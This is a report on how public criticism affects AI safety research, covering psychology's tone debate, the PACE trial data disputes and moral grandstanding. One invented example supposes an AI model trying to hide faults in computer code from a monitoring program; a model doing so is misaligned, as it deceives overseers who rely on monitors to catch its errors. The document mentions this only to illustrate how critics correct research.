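# Public criticism of AI safety research and its effects on rigor and publication

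## What public criticism of AI safety research is and where it happens

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Researchers publish much of their work openly online, where others criticize it in forum posts, on social media, in the press and in papers. Some of this criticism is calm and technical, some is harsh, and some concerns the researcher's motives or employer more than the research. People in the field disagree about its effects. Public criticism may make safety research more rigorous, keep some research from being published, or do both under different conditions.

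Public criticism could plausibly both make research more rigorous and discourage publication, even for the same paper. A critic can find a mistake that the author missed, and an author who expects a hostile reading has a reason to check the result twice. But answering critics takes days, being wrong in front of colleagues is unpleasant, and an author can avoid both by not publishing. habryka and Gabriel Alfour raised these two points in a dialogue on LessWrong, a discussion website where much AI safety work first appears. habryka, who helps run the site, compared removing critical comments to asking a journal to skip peer review. Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, assumed that employees of an AI company would be much less likely to post there if they knew they would be insulted. Neither had measurements of these effects.

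In this report, public criticism means an objection to a named piece of research, published where anyone can read it and made outside confidential peer review (the private assessment of a paper by other researchers before a journal or conference accepts it). Criticism is harsh when its wording or volume harms the author personally, beyond the harm of having been wrong. Volume matters because receiving two hundred objections in one afternoon is hard on a person even if they are all polite.

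### Who does the research

AI safety research is broader than its reputation suggests. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data that makes a system unreliable. Others dealt with deliberate attacks on AI systems, the difficulty of monitoring them, or systems that take dangerous actions while they learn by trial and error. Many of the public disputes are about alignment, the part of the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Alignment researchers often reason about systems more capable than any that exist, so experiments cannot always settle these disputes.

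Companies, universities, nonprofits and at least one government publish AI safety research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) drew its collection of safety papers from a list of 35 laboratories and some individual authors. Its sources included companies such as Anthropic, Google and Meta, the university-based Center for Human-Compatible AI, the nonprofits Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the UK's AI Security Institute. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) offers a rough comparison of universities and companies. From January 2020 to March 2025, the universities it covers produced 438 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI, and the companies produced 255, with credit for joint papers divided among the institutions. These papers made up about a seventh of the universities' output on generative AI and a fifth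 of the companies'.

Counts like these leave out a lot of unreviewed work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concede that their review omits such work on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, which they describe as central platforms for some communities in the field. Independent writers publish there alongside employees of large companies.

### Where the work meets criticism

Conference review is the formal route. In machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, conferences carry more weight than journals. An author submits a paper, a few reviewers read it, and the organizers accept or reject it. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accepted 12,319 papers on all subjects in 2025, up from 3,669 in 2020. Reviewers also had to read the papers that were rejected. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new venue for alignment research,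 describe the pool of conference reviewers as "restricted, rushed, and weakly motivated". They are promoting a rival to the conferences, but threefold growth in five years has very likely strained reviewing.

Much safety research reaches readers before peer review or without it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that safety researchers often publish their work first as preprints, which are papers they post online themselves. Companies also have their own outlets. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic researchers used the company's *Alignment Science Blog* to publish a comparison of techniques for detecting lies by AI models.

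One reason for this is that the conference cycle is slow compared with the pace at which new AI models come out. Another, according to the Alignment Journal, is that traditional journals are often unfamiliar with the alignment literature and the problems that motivate it, while machine learning conferences tend to favor short-term gains in what AI can do. The people who built the Alignment Forum in 2018 also deliberately left out review before publication. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, journals or conferences might once have been the best way to increase discussion, but an online forum now offers more because publication is immediate and many readers rate each post. The page refers to this voting as "peer review," in quotation marks. The new Alignment Journal will also have work made public before review, since it requires authors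 to post a preprint under their own names before it considers a paper. Anyone can therefore criticize the work while the reviewers are still reading it.

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share software, a database and the team that runs them. Anyone may comment on LessWrong, but the Alignment Forum deliberately restricts who can take part. In 2021 it had between 50 and 100 members who could post without review and promote other people's posts. A non-member's submission is accepted or rejected within three days, and in the meantime it is already on LessWrong, open to comment. In a reply to *the alignment forum should have more transparent membership*, one of the people who set up the forum recalled that researchers were almost universally unwilling to take part in an open forum because the quality of open forums is so low. A single post may therefore draw comments from both a small group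 of established researchers and anyone else who reads it. Moderators can remove comments, and some authors have been able to moderate the discussion under their own posts.

On X, formerly Twitter, anyone with an account can join the discussion of a paper. Authors announce papers and critics respond in a few sentences each, and an objection may reach many people who never open the paper.

The press reaches people even further away, including politicians and the author's relatives. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes the outside evaluators who work with Anthropic and OpenAI, and covers doubts about their science and independence. Journalists can also take ready-made comments from pages such as the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* of a new model. Much press coverage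 is about a company or the whole field, and it counts as public criticism in the narrow sense only when it objects to a particular piece of research.

habryka described LessWrong as something like a journal in which all review happens after publication. The comparison is fair up to a point. A journal editor chooses reviewers and makes sure that each paper gets some. Online, readers choose what to review. The Alignment Journal's founders say that a few papers attract deep scrutiny this way, while work outside the very most popular often gets no deep expert review. A flawed paper may therefore stand for years because nobody cared to look at it, and a sound paper with a provocative title may draw hundreds of comments. Attention is uneven among the critics too. Alfour complained that a low-effort critique can draw far more readers than the reply that refutes it, and that an author who faces a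 swarm of questions looks as if he had no answers.

The classic case for letting people criticize one another's work comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) lists organized skepticism as one of the four norms of science. Under this norm, scientists suspend judgment on a claim and test it by evidence and logic, even where other institutions demand respect for it. Merton credited the rarity of fraud in science to the "exacting scrutiny of fellow experts" more than to any special honesty in scientists. On LessWrong or X, the scrutiny comes from non-experts as well as the experts Merton described.

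### Five properties of a criticism

People who argue about "harsh criticism" often mean different things by it. One person may mean a rude but correct error report, and another a polite post that accuses an author of working for the wrong company. It helps to separate a criticism's accuracy, tone and target, the standard the critic applies, and the critic's power over the author.

A criticism is accurate if its objections are true. This can be hard to judge, because readers usually have to react before anyone has settled the question, and a long critique may be right on some points and wrong on others.

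Tone is a matter of wording and is independent of accuracy. habryka gave the example of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Calling him a fraud before the exchange collapsed would have sounded like an insult, but it would have been correct. Tone has received the most attention of the five, partly because of the tone debate, a dispute among psychologists over how scientists may criticize one another in public, which peaked in 2016.

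Criticism may target the work, the person who did it or the employer who paid for it. Alfour said that a comment under a company's safety plan should address the plan, and that someone who wants to say the company is bad should write a separate post. This fits another of Merton's norms, universalism, which forbids scientists to accept or reject a claim because of who makes it. The principle is harder to apply when outsiders cannot rerun an experiment. If a company reports a test on a model that nobody else can use, readers depend on the company's word, so a reason to distrust the company is also a reason to doubt the result. Criticism of people can also turn into moral criticism, and critics may then be accused of moral grandstanding, which means using moral talk in public largely to be thought morally good.

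The standard is what the critic thinks the work should have achieved. The Alignment Journal lists three main criteria for accepting a paper. The claims must be correct, the paper must advance a principled understanding of intelligent systems, and it must be the most valuable thing to read now for at least some alignment researchers. A paper with no errors can fail the third criterion. The journal also rejects most papers that only present a new benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI models), even if the benchmark is well built. A critic who calls a result "not good enough" can therefore mean that it is false, shallow, or true but of little use to anyone at present. Under the most demanding standard, a critic rejects a partial or conditional result because it does not solve the whole alignment problem.

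Power is what the critic can do to the author apart from persuading other readers, such as deciding on the author's next grant or job. The same criticism is harder to ignore from someone with that power than from an anonymous stranger. Power can also be used against critics. The Alignment Journal plans to keep reviewers anonymous while a paper is under review, partly because junior reviewers may otherwise face professional reprisals. Its founders also expect people to be less honest and more combative when the whole exchange is public.

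In this invented case, only the tone of a criticism changes, while the other four properties stay fixed. A doctoral student posts a paper reporting that a monitoring program catches 95 percent of a model's attempts to hide faults in computer code. A researcher at another university, with no influence over the student's career, comments, "The 95 percent figure is too high, because some of the test examples also appear in the training data." Suppose the researcher had instead begun the same comment with "Oh, for God's sake." If the student would have corrected the figure after either version, the rudeness contributed nothing to the correction. If the student would have corrected it after the polite version but withdrawn the paper after the rude one, the rudeness caused the withdrawal. If the student would have ignored the polite version and acted only on the rude one, the rudeness did some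 good.

### Two outcomes and the comparison they require

Research is rigorous to the degree that its published claims are no stronger than their evidence and people find and correct its errors. One visible sign of rigor is uptake, which is a change made in response to criticism, either in the work itself or in how others use it. The student's corrected figure would be an example.

The fact that someone acted on a criticism does not show that it was necessary. The student might have noticed the overlap a week later, or a conference reviewer might have caught it in the spring. The effect of criticism on rigor is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and sometimes that difference is only a few months in which fewer people relied on a wrong number. Counting public corrections can also understate the effect, because an author who fears critics may check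 the data before posting, leaving no correction to count.

Publication, the other outcome, covers whether research appears, when, and in what form. Criticism can reduce it through a chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful and useful work or speech because they fear the reaction. The usual mechanism is self-censorship, an author's decision to drop, delay or reword work to avoid that reaction. The comparison is harder to make here because a paper that nobody posted leaves little trace. A researcher who stops posting after a week of criticism on X may have stopped because of the criticism, or because of a new job, a company's secrecy rules or a result that didn't hold up. Surveying researchers who still publish doesn't help much, since the sample leaves out those who gave up. Not every missing paper is a loss, because an author who shelves an unsound result for fear of criticism has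 arguably done what peer review is meant to do.

The two outcomes also affect each other. Suppose ten groups each have a paper ready to publish, and four of the papers have unsound results. If fear of critics leads two of the groups with unsound results not to publish, the unsound share of published papers falls from 40 to 25 percent, even though no paper has improved. If two groups with sound results hold back instead, perhaps because careful people worry more, the share rises to 50 percent.

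## Harsh tone, personal attack and the dispute in psychology

The best documented dispute over harsh criticism in science took place among psychologists and grew out of the replication crisis. From around 2011, researchers tried to replicate, or repeat, well-known studies in social psychology, which deals with how people affect one another's thoughts and behavior, and often failed to get the original results. Critics blamed much of the crisis on p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the one with the lowest p-value. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one in the study, and choosing the lowest of several can make noise look like a discovery. Researchers can p-hack without being dishonest, and dropping one odd participant after looking at the data can be enough.

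Journals had accepted such results. In 2011, a leading psychology journal even published experiments that seemed to show people sensing future events, after four reviewers had read the paper. Much of the criticism that followed appeared on blogs, Twitter and Facebook, where nobody had to approve it first.

### The leaked draft and the published column

In September 2016, a draft column by Susan Fiske, a social psychologist at Princeton University and former president of the Association for Psychological Science, leaked before the association's magazine printed it. Discover's *Terrorist Fiske Jab* reported that she accused online critics of "trash-talk", called them "destructo-critics" and wrote of "methodological terrorism".

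Fiske replaced that last phrase with "methodological intimidation" in the published column, *A Call to Change Science's Culture of Shaming*, and weakened several claims of fact. She had written in the draft that colleagues were leaving psychology because of vicious critics, but she changed this to say that colleagues "have reported leaving" because of what they see as viciousness. She also strengthened her concession that not all self-appointed critics behave unethically, writing instead that most do not.

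Fiske wrote that the revision reflected "some of the more constructive responses" to what she called an online firestorm. By her own account, public criticism improved the column, though an editor might have asked for the same changes in private. The best-known replies address the draft, so some of their objections apply less to the final text. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni wrote one of these replies, *There is no “tone” problem in psychology*. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University who had also criticized Fiske's research, wrote another.

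### Fiske's argument and the replies

Fiske argued that some critics attack researchers personally, that the number of demands can overwhelm a researcher, and that people are leaving the field as a result. She concluded that criticism should go through channels where an editor or moderator checks its tone and substance.

Her evidence of personal attacks came partly from her own experience. Someone had posted that her late father, a methodologist, would be ashamed of her. Other researchers told her that critics had publicly called them dishonest, incompetent or mercenary. She had also heard of critics sending unsolicited attacks to tenure committees, which decide whether a university gives a researcher a permanent post. Yarkoni accepted that such things happen but doubted that they were common, since any field with thousands of researchers will contain a few who are publicly unpleasant. Not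 all the insults came from the critics. Dan Gilbert, a Harvard psychologist, had called a group of replicators "shameless little bullies".

Yarkoni also argued that a critic's manners don't affect whether the critic is right. Suppose a man yells that your car's engine is on fire and keeps insulting you while you look for an extinguisher. You don't have to thank him, but you do have to put out the fire. A researcher may likewise object to an insult but still has to answer the argument. The analogy is right that rudeness doesn't make a criticism wrong, but it makes checking look too easy. The driver can see the flames by turning round, whereas a researcher may need a day to find out whether a statistical objection is sound. If she has thirty objections to check, she may reasonably start with those from people who seem to want an answer, so a correct objection from a rude critic will wait longer.

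Other complaints were less about tone than about the volume of demands. More than one scientist had told Fiske of requests for a different data set every week for months, which took up all their research time for a semester or more. Others complained of automated messages that corrected p-values over trivial differences in rounding. A reader replied under the column that researchers who posted their data publicly would get no such requests, and that anyone who needs a semester to share a data set is probably doing something wrong. The reader added that statcheck, the program behind some automated comments, had analyzed about 50,000 papers and so was hardly singling anyone out. Posting data publicly is a fair answer for ordinary experimental data, but it helps less with requests for explanations or with confidential patient records.

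The most serious claim is that criticism drives people out of the field. Fiske had heard from graduate students giving up on academia, assistant professors afraid to come up for tenure, and senior colleagues retiring early. She named nobody because, she wrote, "these dozens of individuals" feared retaliation. Yarkoni rewrote her paragraph twice. In one version people were leaving because psychology's standards were so low, and in the other because their supervisors bullied them. Both sounded as alarming as the original, and he thought both, like the original, described things that really happen. None of the three paragraphs included an estimate of how often they happen.

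People who fear retaliation would naturally ask for anonymity, so it does not discredit Fiske's witnesses. But Fiske is a prominent psychologist who sympathizes with the targets of criticism, so she will hear from many people who feel wronged and few who were not bothered. Her testimony is good evidence that some people believed critics were driving them out, but it cannot show how many would otherwise have stayed. Researchers have since surveyed scientists about how much they fear for their reputations, but neither Fiske nor Yarkoni cited such a survey.

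As Yarkoni relays the argument, Gelman replied that for every researcher who misses out on a job because of a critic, three others whom Fiske had not heard from may have missed out because their careful work took longer and looked less exciting. The figure of three is a guess, since neither Gelman nor Fiske had a count. But Gelman was right that jobs are scarce and that people also lose careers when flashy, unsound work goes uncriticized.

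Yarkoni went further and called fear of criticism healthy. He said he tries to write as if a hostile panel will read every sentence, and he changes or removes whatever he would attack himself. He had no doubt that he would produce more papers if he expected only friendly readers, but he thought they would be considerably worse.

The critics answered that journals had already failed to correct errors. Gelman argued that journals and authors often resist corrections so strongly that social media had become the only reasonable way to point out mistakes. In *Replication initiatives will not salvage the trustworthiness of psychology*, the psychologist James Coyne recalls that he and a colleague wrote a letter to the editor about a disputed medical trial and received "the usual unsatisfactory reply" from its authors. Even a published rebuttal may change little, because citation studies have found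 that researchers often go on citing refuted papers. These failures are a strong reason not to give journals a monopoly on criticism, but a weaker defense of having no moderation, because the moderator need not be the journal that published the mistake. Fiske herself approved of social media groups that check individual posts.

### Whom complaints about tone protect

Some reformers suspected that established researchers talked about tone to protect themselves. The argument resumed in January 2018, after Pardis Sabeti, a Harvard biologist, wrote in the *Boston Globe* that attacks on social psychologists had become so personal and threatening that perhaps nobody in the field would speak up for those attacked. *Tone deaf?* (2018), an article from the British Psychological Society, collected the reactions. Gilbert and Steven Pinker, also at Harvard, sided with Sabeti. Gilbert added that a "gotcha"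 culture makes scientists too fearful to explore. Chris Chambers of Cardiff University replied that anyone who argues about tone is playing the opponents' game by the opponents' rules. He also said the claim that criticism puts young people off science was unsubstantiated. In *Slate*, Daniel Engber pointed out that nearly all of Sabeti's examples of cruel language came from Gelman's blog and its comments, and concerned one researcher, Amy Cuddy.

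Chambers had a point about rank. The association's president had invited Fiske to write the column in which she complained, and the people who run journals also tend to be established. But researchers without tenure have the most to lose from a public attack. Fiske's witnesses included students and assistant professors, and Yarkoni mentions that Gelman and others had severely criticized a paper by Alec Beall, an early-career researcher, on whether fertile women are more likely to wear red shirts. A rule against insults would also have protected the replicators from Gilbert. And a complaint may be true even if it serves the person who makes it, as Yarkoni says of criticism.

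A reader commenting on Fiske's column argued on behalf of patients that policing tone favors those in authority and shuts out the people most desperate for better research. The reader cited PACE, a medical trial, and said its researchers had described patients' complaints and requests as harassment until a tribunal rejected the researchers' concerns. The tribunals' decisions are more mixed than the reader suggested. Coyne's letter to the editor was about the same trial.

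### The PACE trial

The PACE trial tested treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, a disabling illness of unknown cause that many patients call ME. Researchers at Queen Mary University of London, King's College London and Oxford recruited 641 patients and randomly assigned them to specialist medical care alone, or to the same care plus cognitive behavior therapy (a talking treatment), graded exercise, or pacing, in which patients adapt their activity to the illness. The researchers reported in *The Lancet* in 2011 that, after a year, cognitive behavior therapy and graded exercise had improved patients' own ratings of fatigue and physical function more than pacing or medical care alone. They later reported that more than a fifth of the patients who had either treatment recovered.

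Critics objected that the researchers had departed from the trial's published plan, including its definition of recovery, and that patients knew which treatment they were getting when they rated their own health. Some asked Queen Mary for data and documents under the UK's Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from a public body. The body may refuse a "vexatious" request, roughly one that makes unjustified or improper use of the procedure. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) rules on complaints about refusals, and the First-tier Tribunal hears appeals. The ICO and the tribunal decided many cases about PACE, including these five.

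| Date | What the requester wanted | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | Minutes of the committees that ran the trial | Tribunal let the university refuse |
| March 2015 | When the researchers changed the recovery criteria | ICO let the university refuse, as vexatious |
| August 2016 | Anonymized patient data | Tribunal ordered release, by two votes to one |
| By April 2019 | Numbers of harassment incidents and information requests | Tribunal let the university refuse |
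| July 2019 | Minutes of the groups that planned the analysis and publications | Tribunal let the university refuse, as vexatious |

Critics usually cite the 2016 case. Alem Matthees, a patient, had asked in March 2014 for the data needed to calculate the results as the original plan required. According to Retraction Watch's *UK tribunal orders release of data from controversial chronic fatigue syndrome study* (2016), Queen Mary replied that someone might identify the patients, that they had not agreed to publication, and that "certain groups" might be hostile to them. ICO (2015) ordered release, and the university appealed. Eliot Smith's *Tribunal orders release of PACE Trial data* (2016) reproduces a statement in which the university said it did share data, but only with researchers who accepted confidentiality and agreed a statistical plan in advance. The university lost the appeal after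 spending over £200,000 on it, as Anderssen reported for a patients' campaign in *Tribunal orders release of PACE data* (2016).

The 2016 panel rejected the portrayal of activists as dangerous, calling the account by the university's expert witness "grossly exaggerated" and finding that the only actual evidence was of one person heckling a researcher at a seminar. The First-tier Tribunal quoted those words in its spring 2019 decision, which also set out the legal grounds of the earlier case. Matthees's case depended on whether the data were personal or confidential, so the panel did not have to decide whether his request, or anyone else's, was harassment.

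Other panels took the researchers' complaints more seriously. The First-tier Tribunal (2013) had seen abusive emails to researchers and accepted that people had left the field "in the face of hostile irrational criticism and threats". It thought the request for minutes was part of a campaign that was "playing the man and not the ball". The spring 2019 panel considered the university's claim of harassment and the campaigners' claim that the university exaggerated the harassment to silence them. It said neither claim was "wholly without substance". It noted that Michael Sharpe, one of the trial's lead investigators, had just announced that he was giving up research on the illness because of the abuse.

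In the July 2019 case, John Peters had asked politely for the minutes of two of the trial's groups. The First-tier Tribunal (2019) accepted that he was not malicious, had not acted in concert with others and had raised matters of public interest, but it still held that his request was vexatious. Queen Mary had received 63 requests about PACE between February 2011 and September 2018, with about ten people responsible for well over half. A quick search had also found at least 34 sets of minutes that someone would have to read and redact. In the panel's view, the requests and the criticism elsewhere had together caused "a degree of harassment" to staff. The trial's researchers had similarly written in *The planning, implementation and publication of a complex intervention trial* that none of the formal complaints against them had been upheld, but that answering them had taken considerable time.

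Ordering the release of data while protecting minutes is defensible because outsiders need the data to check a result, and they can usually do so without knowing who said what in a committee. The refusal in ICO's *Queen Mary University of London* (2015) does not fit this distinction well. The request about when researchers changed their definition of recovery was a question about the science, and labeling it vexatious left a reasonable doubt unanswered.

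Once critics had the data, they reanalyzed the trial in *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome*, using methods closer to the original plan. In *Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder fail to restore confidence in the PACE trial*, Wilshire and Kindlon (2019) summarize the reanalysis as showing that the evidence for both treatments is weak under the original outcomes and analyses. Kindlon is himself a patient. In *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, the trial's researchers stand by their findings. Part of the disagreement is over the purpose of a trial's plan. Wilshire and Kindlon consider it binding, and they say the researchers treat it as a draft open to improvement.

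Coyne had meanwhile asked for the data behind a related paper in *PLOS ONE*. He says the authors had promised to make the data available as a condition of publication. King's College London called his request vexatious, and by his account the authors also attacked his character and motives. The journal later published an *Expression of Concern*, a formal warning to readers. The authors objected that their ethics committee had advised against public release and that they had offered summary data instead.

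PACE therefore supports both sides of the wider argument. Outsiders obtained data that the university had withheld for more than two years, and used it to test a prominent result that might otherwise have gone unchecked. By 2019 abuse had also driven out at least one senior researcher, Sharpe, by his own account. But the people who abused him may not have been the people who asked for data, and Matthees got the data through an ordinary legal request.

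### Codes, virtues and a moderator's year

In *The Tone Debate* (2021), Derksen and Field examine how psychologists tried to settle how they should argue. These attempts included codes of conduct, appeals to virtues such as humility, and practices through which researchers try to change themselves. Fiske's column mentions one such effort, an online statement in favor of "open, critical, civil, and inclusive" discussion that psychologists could sign. Some psychologists also questioned the combative style of debate that scientists in many fields take for granted. Derksen and Field compare these efforts with those of Robert Boyle, a 17th-century experimenter who wanted natural philosophers to dispute one another's findings without attacking one another. In their analysis, rules about how to argue are closely connected to ideas about what a good scientist is like and how a scientific community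 should be organized.

General calls for civility have a practical weakness, which Yarkoni noticed in Fiske's. The people she had in mind would probably have described their own criticism as harsh but reasonable, so they had no reason to change. The Discover writer wanted her to name the offenders, partly so that everyone else could see where she drew the line. Fiske had declined to do so in the draft because, she said, smear tactics were already damaging the field. Both positions are understandable, since it is hard to tell what a rule forbids without examples, but people soon start arguing about the examples instead of the rule.

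Moderators have to decide case by case. The social psychologist Michael Inzlicht spent a year moderating a Facebook group where psychologists had many of these disputes. In *My Year Moderating the Psychology Wars*, Inzlicht (2025) calls it the worst year of his academic life. Fiske recommended moderation without considering this burden on moderators. Inzlicht describes a weekly cycle in which a famous finding failed to replicate on Monday and the critics gloated on Tuesday. Then the defenders questioned the replicators' ability and motives, the critics accused an eminent professor of "scientific doping", and by Friday someone was in tears. This is surely a caricature, and he was writing about nine years later. But he had gone from believing the old findings to doubting them, and he criticizes both sides.

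### Tone, accuracy and target in practice

People in this dispute found it hard to separate attacks on the work from attacks on the person. One reader told Yarkoni that criticism does not divide neatly into personal insults and substantive points. "This result is p-hacked" is a statement about an analysis, but many researchers hear it as an accusation of cheating. Yarkoni answered that virtually everyone p-hacks to some degree, often without knowing it, and that the useful question is how much. A critic who wants the analysis fixed could say which choices distorted the result without using the term "p-hacked".

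Careful wording cannot always keep criticism from hurting. Yarkoni imagines a geneticist listening to a researcher who studies how parenting shapes children. Parents also pass on genes, so a resemblance between parent and child does not show that the parenting caused it. However courteously the geneticist says this, she is still telling a colleague that years of work cannot support its conclusions. Hurt feelings are therefore poor evidence that a critic behaved badly. Inoffensive wording is not proof of good conduct either, since the tribunal in Peters's case found nothing offensive in his requests but still counted them toward a burden that staff experienced as harassment.

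Yarkoni admitted that it is an open question whether rudeness gets results. He could recall about as many cases in which authors dismissed a criticism because of its tone as cases in which they ignored it until someone named individuals. Coyne was proud of an intemperate tweet about PACE and believed it had marked a turning point in how people treated the patients. He may be right that anger drew attention to the case, but the tribunal that released the data was ruling on confidentiality, and none of its reported reasons depended on anyone having been rude.

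Fiske and Yarkoni nearly agreed about motives. Fiske wrote that speculation about a scientist's motives has no place in respectful peer review. Yarkoni proposed that everyone stop discussing motives, including authors who dismiss a failed replication by saying the replicator wants to be famous.

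## Moral grandstanding and moral criticism of safety researchers

Some critics of AI safety research object to it on moral grounds, saying that a researcher works for the wrong company or that a project makes the world more dangerous. The people they criticize may reply that the critic is only showing off, or grandstanding. In *Moral Grandstanding*, the philosophers Tosi and Warmke (2016) describe a typical grandstander as someone who wants others to think she is morally respectable (the "recognition desire") and who says or writes something in public to make them think so (the "grandstanding expression"). An accusation of grandstanding is therefore a claim about motive, a subject that Fiske and Yarkoni both wanted critics to avoid.

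Nearly everyone wants others to think well of them, so the definition of grandstanding needs a threshold. Tosi and Warmke suggest asking whether the speaker would be disappointed to learn that nobody thought better of her for what she said. The desire need not be her only or strongest motive. She may want to look like a champion of workers' rights and also want workers to have more rights. Tosi and Warmke (2021) add in *Moral Grandstanding as a Threat to Free Expression* that people can grandstand without realizing it. They also distinguish grandstanders who seek admiration from those who want others to fear becoming their next target.

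### Forms of grandstanding

Tosi and Warmke list five forms that grandstanding often takes. In the later essay they replace the last one, claims of self-evidence, with the broader habit of dismissing anyone who disagrees. Each form resembles some innocent behavior, and they point out most of these resemblances themselves.

| Form | Example | What else can look like this |
|---|---|---|
| Piling on (repeating what others have said in order to join the right side) | A group has already agreed on a petition, and someone adds that it is "vital to the cause of justice" | Showing solidarity |
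| Ramping up (making stronger and stronger claims) | One person wants a senator censured, the next wants the senator removed from office, and a third wants criminal charges | Believing that the case deserves a stronger response |
| Trumping up (finding a moral problem where there is none) | In 2014 the Republican strategist Karl Rove called President Obama disrespectful for saluting two Marines with a coffee cup in his hand | Noticing a real problem that others have missed |
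| Excessive emotion | Mourners wailed theatrically at the funeral procession of the North Korean leader Kim Jong Il | Being as upset as one looks |
| Claims of self-evidence | Someone refuses to go on talking to anybody who cannot see the right response | Refusing to debate a view that deserves no hearing, such as a defense of slavery |

Tosi and Warmke do not claim to know that Rove was grandstanding. Someone who behaves in one of these ways is grandstanding only if a desire for recognition is a large part of why they do it.

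Grandstanding differs from lying. A liar says what she believes to be false, but Tosi and Warmke suspect that most grandstanders believe what they say. Grandstanding also differs from hypocrisy. In *Moral Grandstanding and the Norms of Moral Discourse*, Flowerree and Satta imagine a man named Adam who calls adultery loathsome while cheating on his spouse. Adam is a hypocrite, but he may be speaking out of guilt or to hide the affair. A grandstander may live exactly as she tells others to.

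Sincere moral criticism is harder to separate from grandstanding, since one comment can be both. A critic may honestly believe that a company is endangering the public and also badly want credit for saying so. She may also be right about the company, and Tosi and Warmke state that grandstanding alone is not enough to conclude that someone is wrong. Trumping up, which means claiming a moral problem where none exists, is the only form of grandstanding that has to involve a mistake.

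### The cost of dissent

In their first paper, Tosi and Warmke argue that grandstanding makes people cynical about moral talk, leaves them less able to feel outrage, and pushes groups toward extreme views. They concede that it can also do good, for example by creating pressure for a reform the public might otherwise have ignored. Their later essay is more relevant to research because in it they argue that grandstanding makes it harder for people to disagree with their own group and to change their minds.

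Suppose most members of a group favor some policy and members can win admiration through moral talk. The surest way to win it is to repeat the popular view or mock its opponents. A member with a good objection has little to gain by raising it, and if she does, she gives everyone else a chance to show loyalty by correcting her. Members who don't correct her may look disloyal, so even people who half agree with her may join in. Outsiders could raise the missing objections, but they want to impress their own group, which is easier to do by ridiculing the other side than by describing it fairly.

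Tosi and Warmke argue that admitting a change of mind is even riskier than dissenting. A dissenter can protect herself by first affirming that she shares the group's values, but someone who announces that the group's central belief is false cannot. They cite psychological research on the "black sheep effect", the tendency to judge a deviant member of one's own group more harshly than an outsider. In AI safety, a critic of AI companies who comes to think that working for one is defensible could be judged this way.

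All of this is inferred from incentives, which depend on what a group admires. Tosi and Warmke think some groups admire dissenters, but not many. They cite a 2017 survey by Gallup and the Knight Foundation in which 61 percent of American college students said that the climate on campus kept people from speaking freely, up from 54 percent the year before. The survey doesn't show that grandstanding is the reason.

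Tosi and Warmke have also studied grandstanding empirically with Joshua Grubbs and other colleagues. They report that their work, published in *PLOS ONE* in 2019, suggests grandstanding is relatively common in public discussion and equally common on both sides of American politics. The work doesn't estimate how common it is among AI researchers, and surveys of motives may miss people who grandstand without knowing it.

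### Whether observers can recognize it

Even if grandstanding is common, it may be hard to identify. Tosi and Warmke wrote in a 2020 book that nobody can be certain of another person's motives, but that grandstanding often seems obvious to those who know the speaker's character, tone and history. Flowerree and Satta think this is far too optimistic, because grandstanders try to sound like people who are not grandstanding, and observers usually lack the context to tell them apart. People also think worse of outsiders than of their own side, and on social media they often see posts meant for somebody else's friends.

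In one of Flowerree and Satta's hypothetical examples, Dan corrects his relatives about recycling and posts online that he is disgusted by other people's apathy about the environment. His brother-in-law Jim decides that Dan wants attention. But Dan's sister is an environmental lawyer, his best friend from college is a conservationist, and he had just read several alarming articles when he wrote the post. He was tactless, but he was venting real anger. Flowerree and Satta can stipulate this because they invented Dan, but Jim could have learned it only by getting to know him much better.

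People can misjudge each other's motives even when they belong to the same group. In another example, Neha and Divya work together and support the same political movement. Neha gives money and thinks actions matter more than words, so she suspects that Divya's frequent tweets are a performance. She doesn't know that Divya also gives money, or that Divya tweets because friends have told her silence is complicity.

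Flowerree and Satta therefore propose that people should, by default, avoid concluding that someone else is grandstanding. They allow exceptions, most plausibly when the observer knows the speaker very well. Consistent hypocrisy might justify another, although they doubt that calling the speaker a grandstander would then add much. In ordinary cases, they say, people should respond to what a speaker says and object to visible disrespect, such as a dismissive tone.

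They support this advice by comparing two crowds. A million people who sign a petition for clean water in Flint, Michigan, have probably harmed nobody, even if half of them only want to impress potential romantic partners, but a million people who send vitriol to someone who posted a photo of a meal at the fast-food chain Chick-fil-A have done harm whatever their motives. The comparison is persuasive about how to treat individuals, but it doesn't refute the argument about incentives, because a group can reward moral display even if nobody can tell which members are doing it for the reward.

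Another objection is that audiences correct for grandstanding on their own. In *Moral grandstanding and unhealthy cynicism*, an essay in an undergraduate journal, Li argues that anyone cynical enough to suspect grandstanding must be aware of it, and will therefore discount empty statements or check the important ones. Li's example is Volkswagen, which promoted its cars as low in emissions until outsiders tested them and exposed a scandal. But the testers caught a false claim about emissions, and would have caught it just as easily if the company had cared only about sales.

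Discounting also requires listeners to know whom to discount. If Flowerree and Satta are right, they will often guess wrong and ignore sincere people. Li answers that it is enough to recognize some grandstanders. That may address the worry about cynicism, but it doesn't protect dissenters. A researcher can recognize a pile-on as grandstanding and still keep quiet, because the people piling on will attack her if she speaks.

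### The charge that safety work helps companies race

One moral charge against safety researchers at AI companies is that their work helps the companies race one another to build more powerful systems. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) makes this charge at length on LessWrong. Richard Ngo used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, so he is criticizing former colleagues and often himself.

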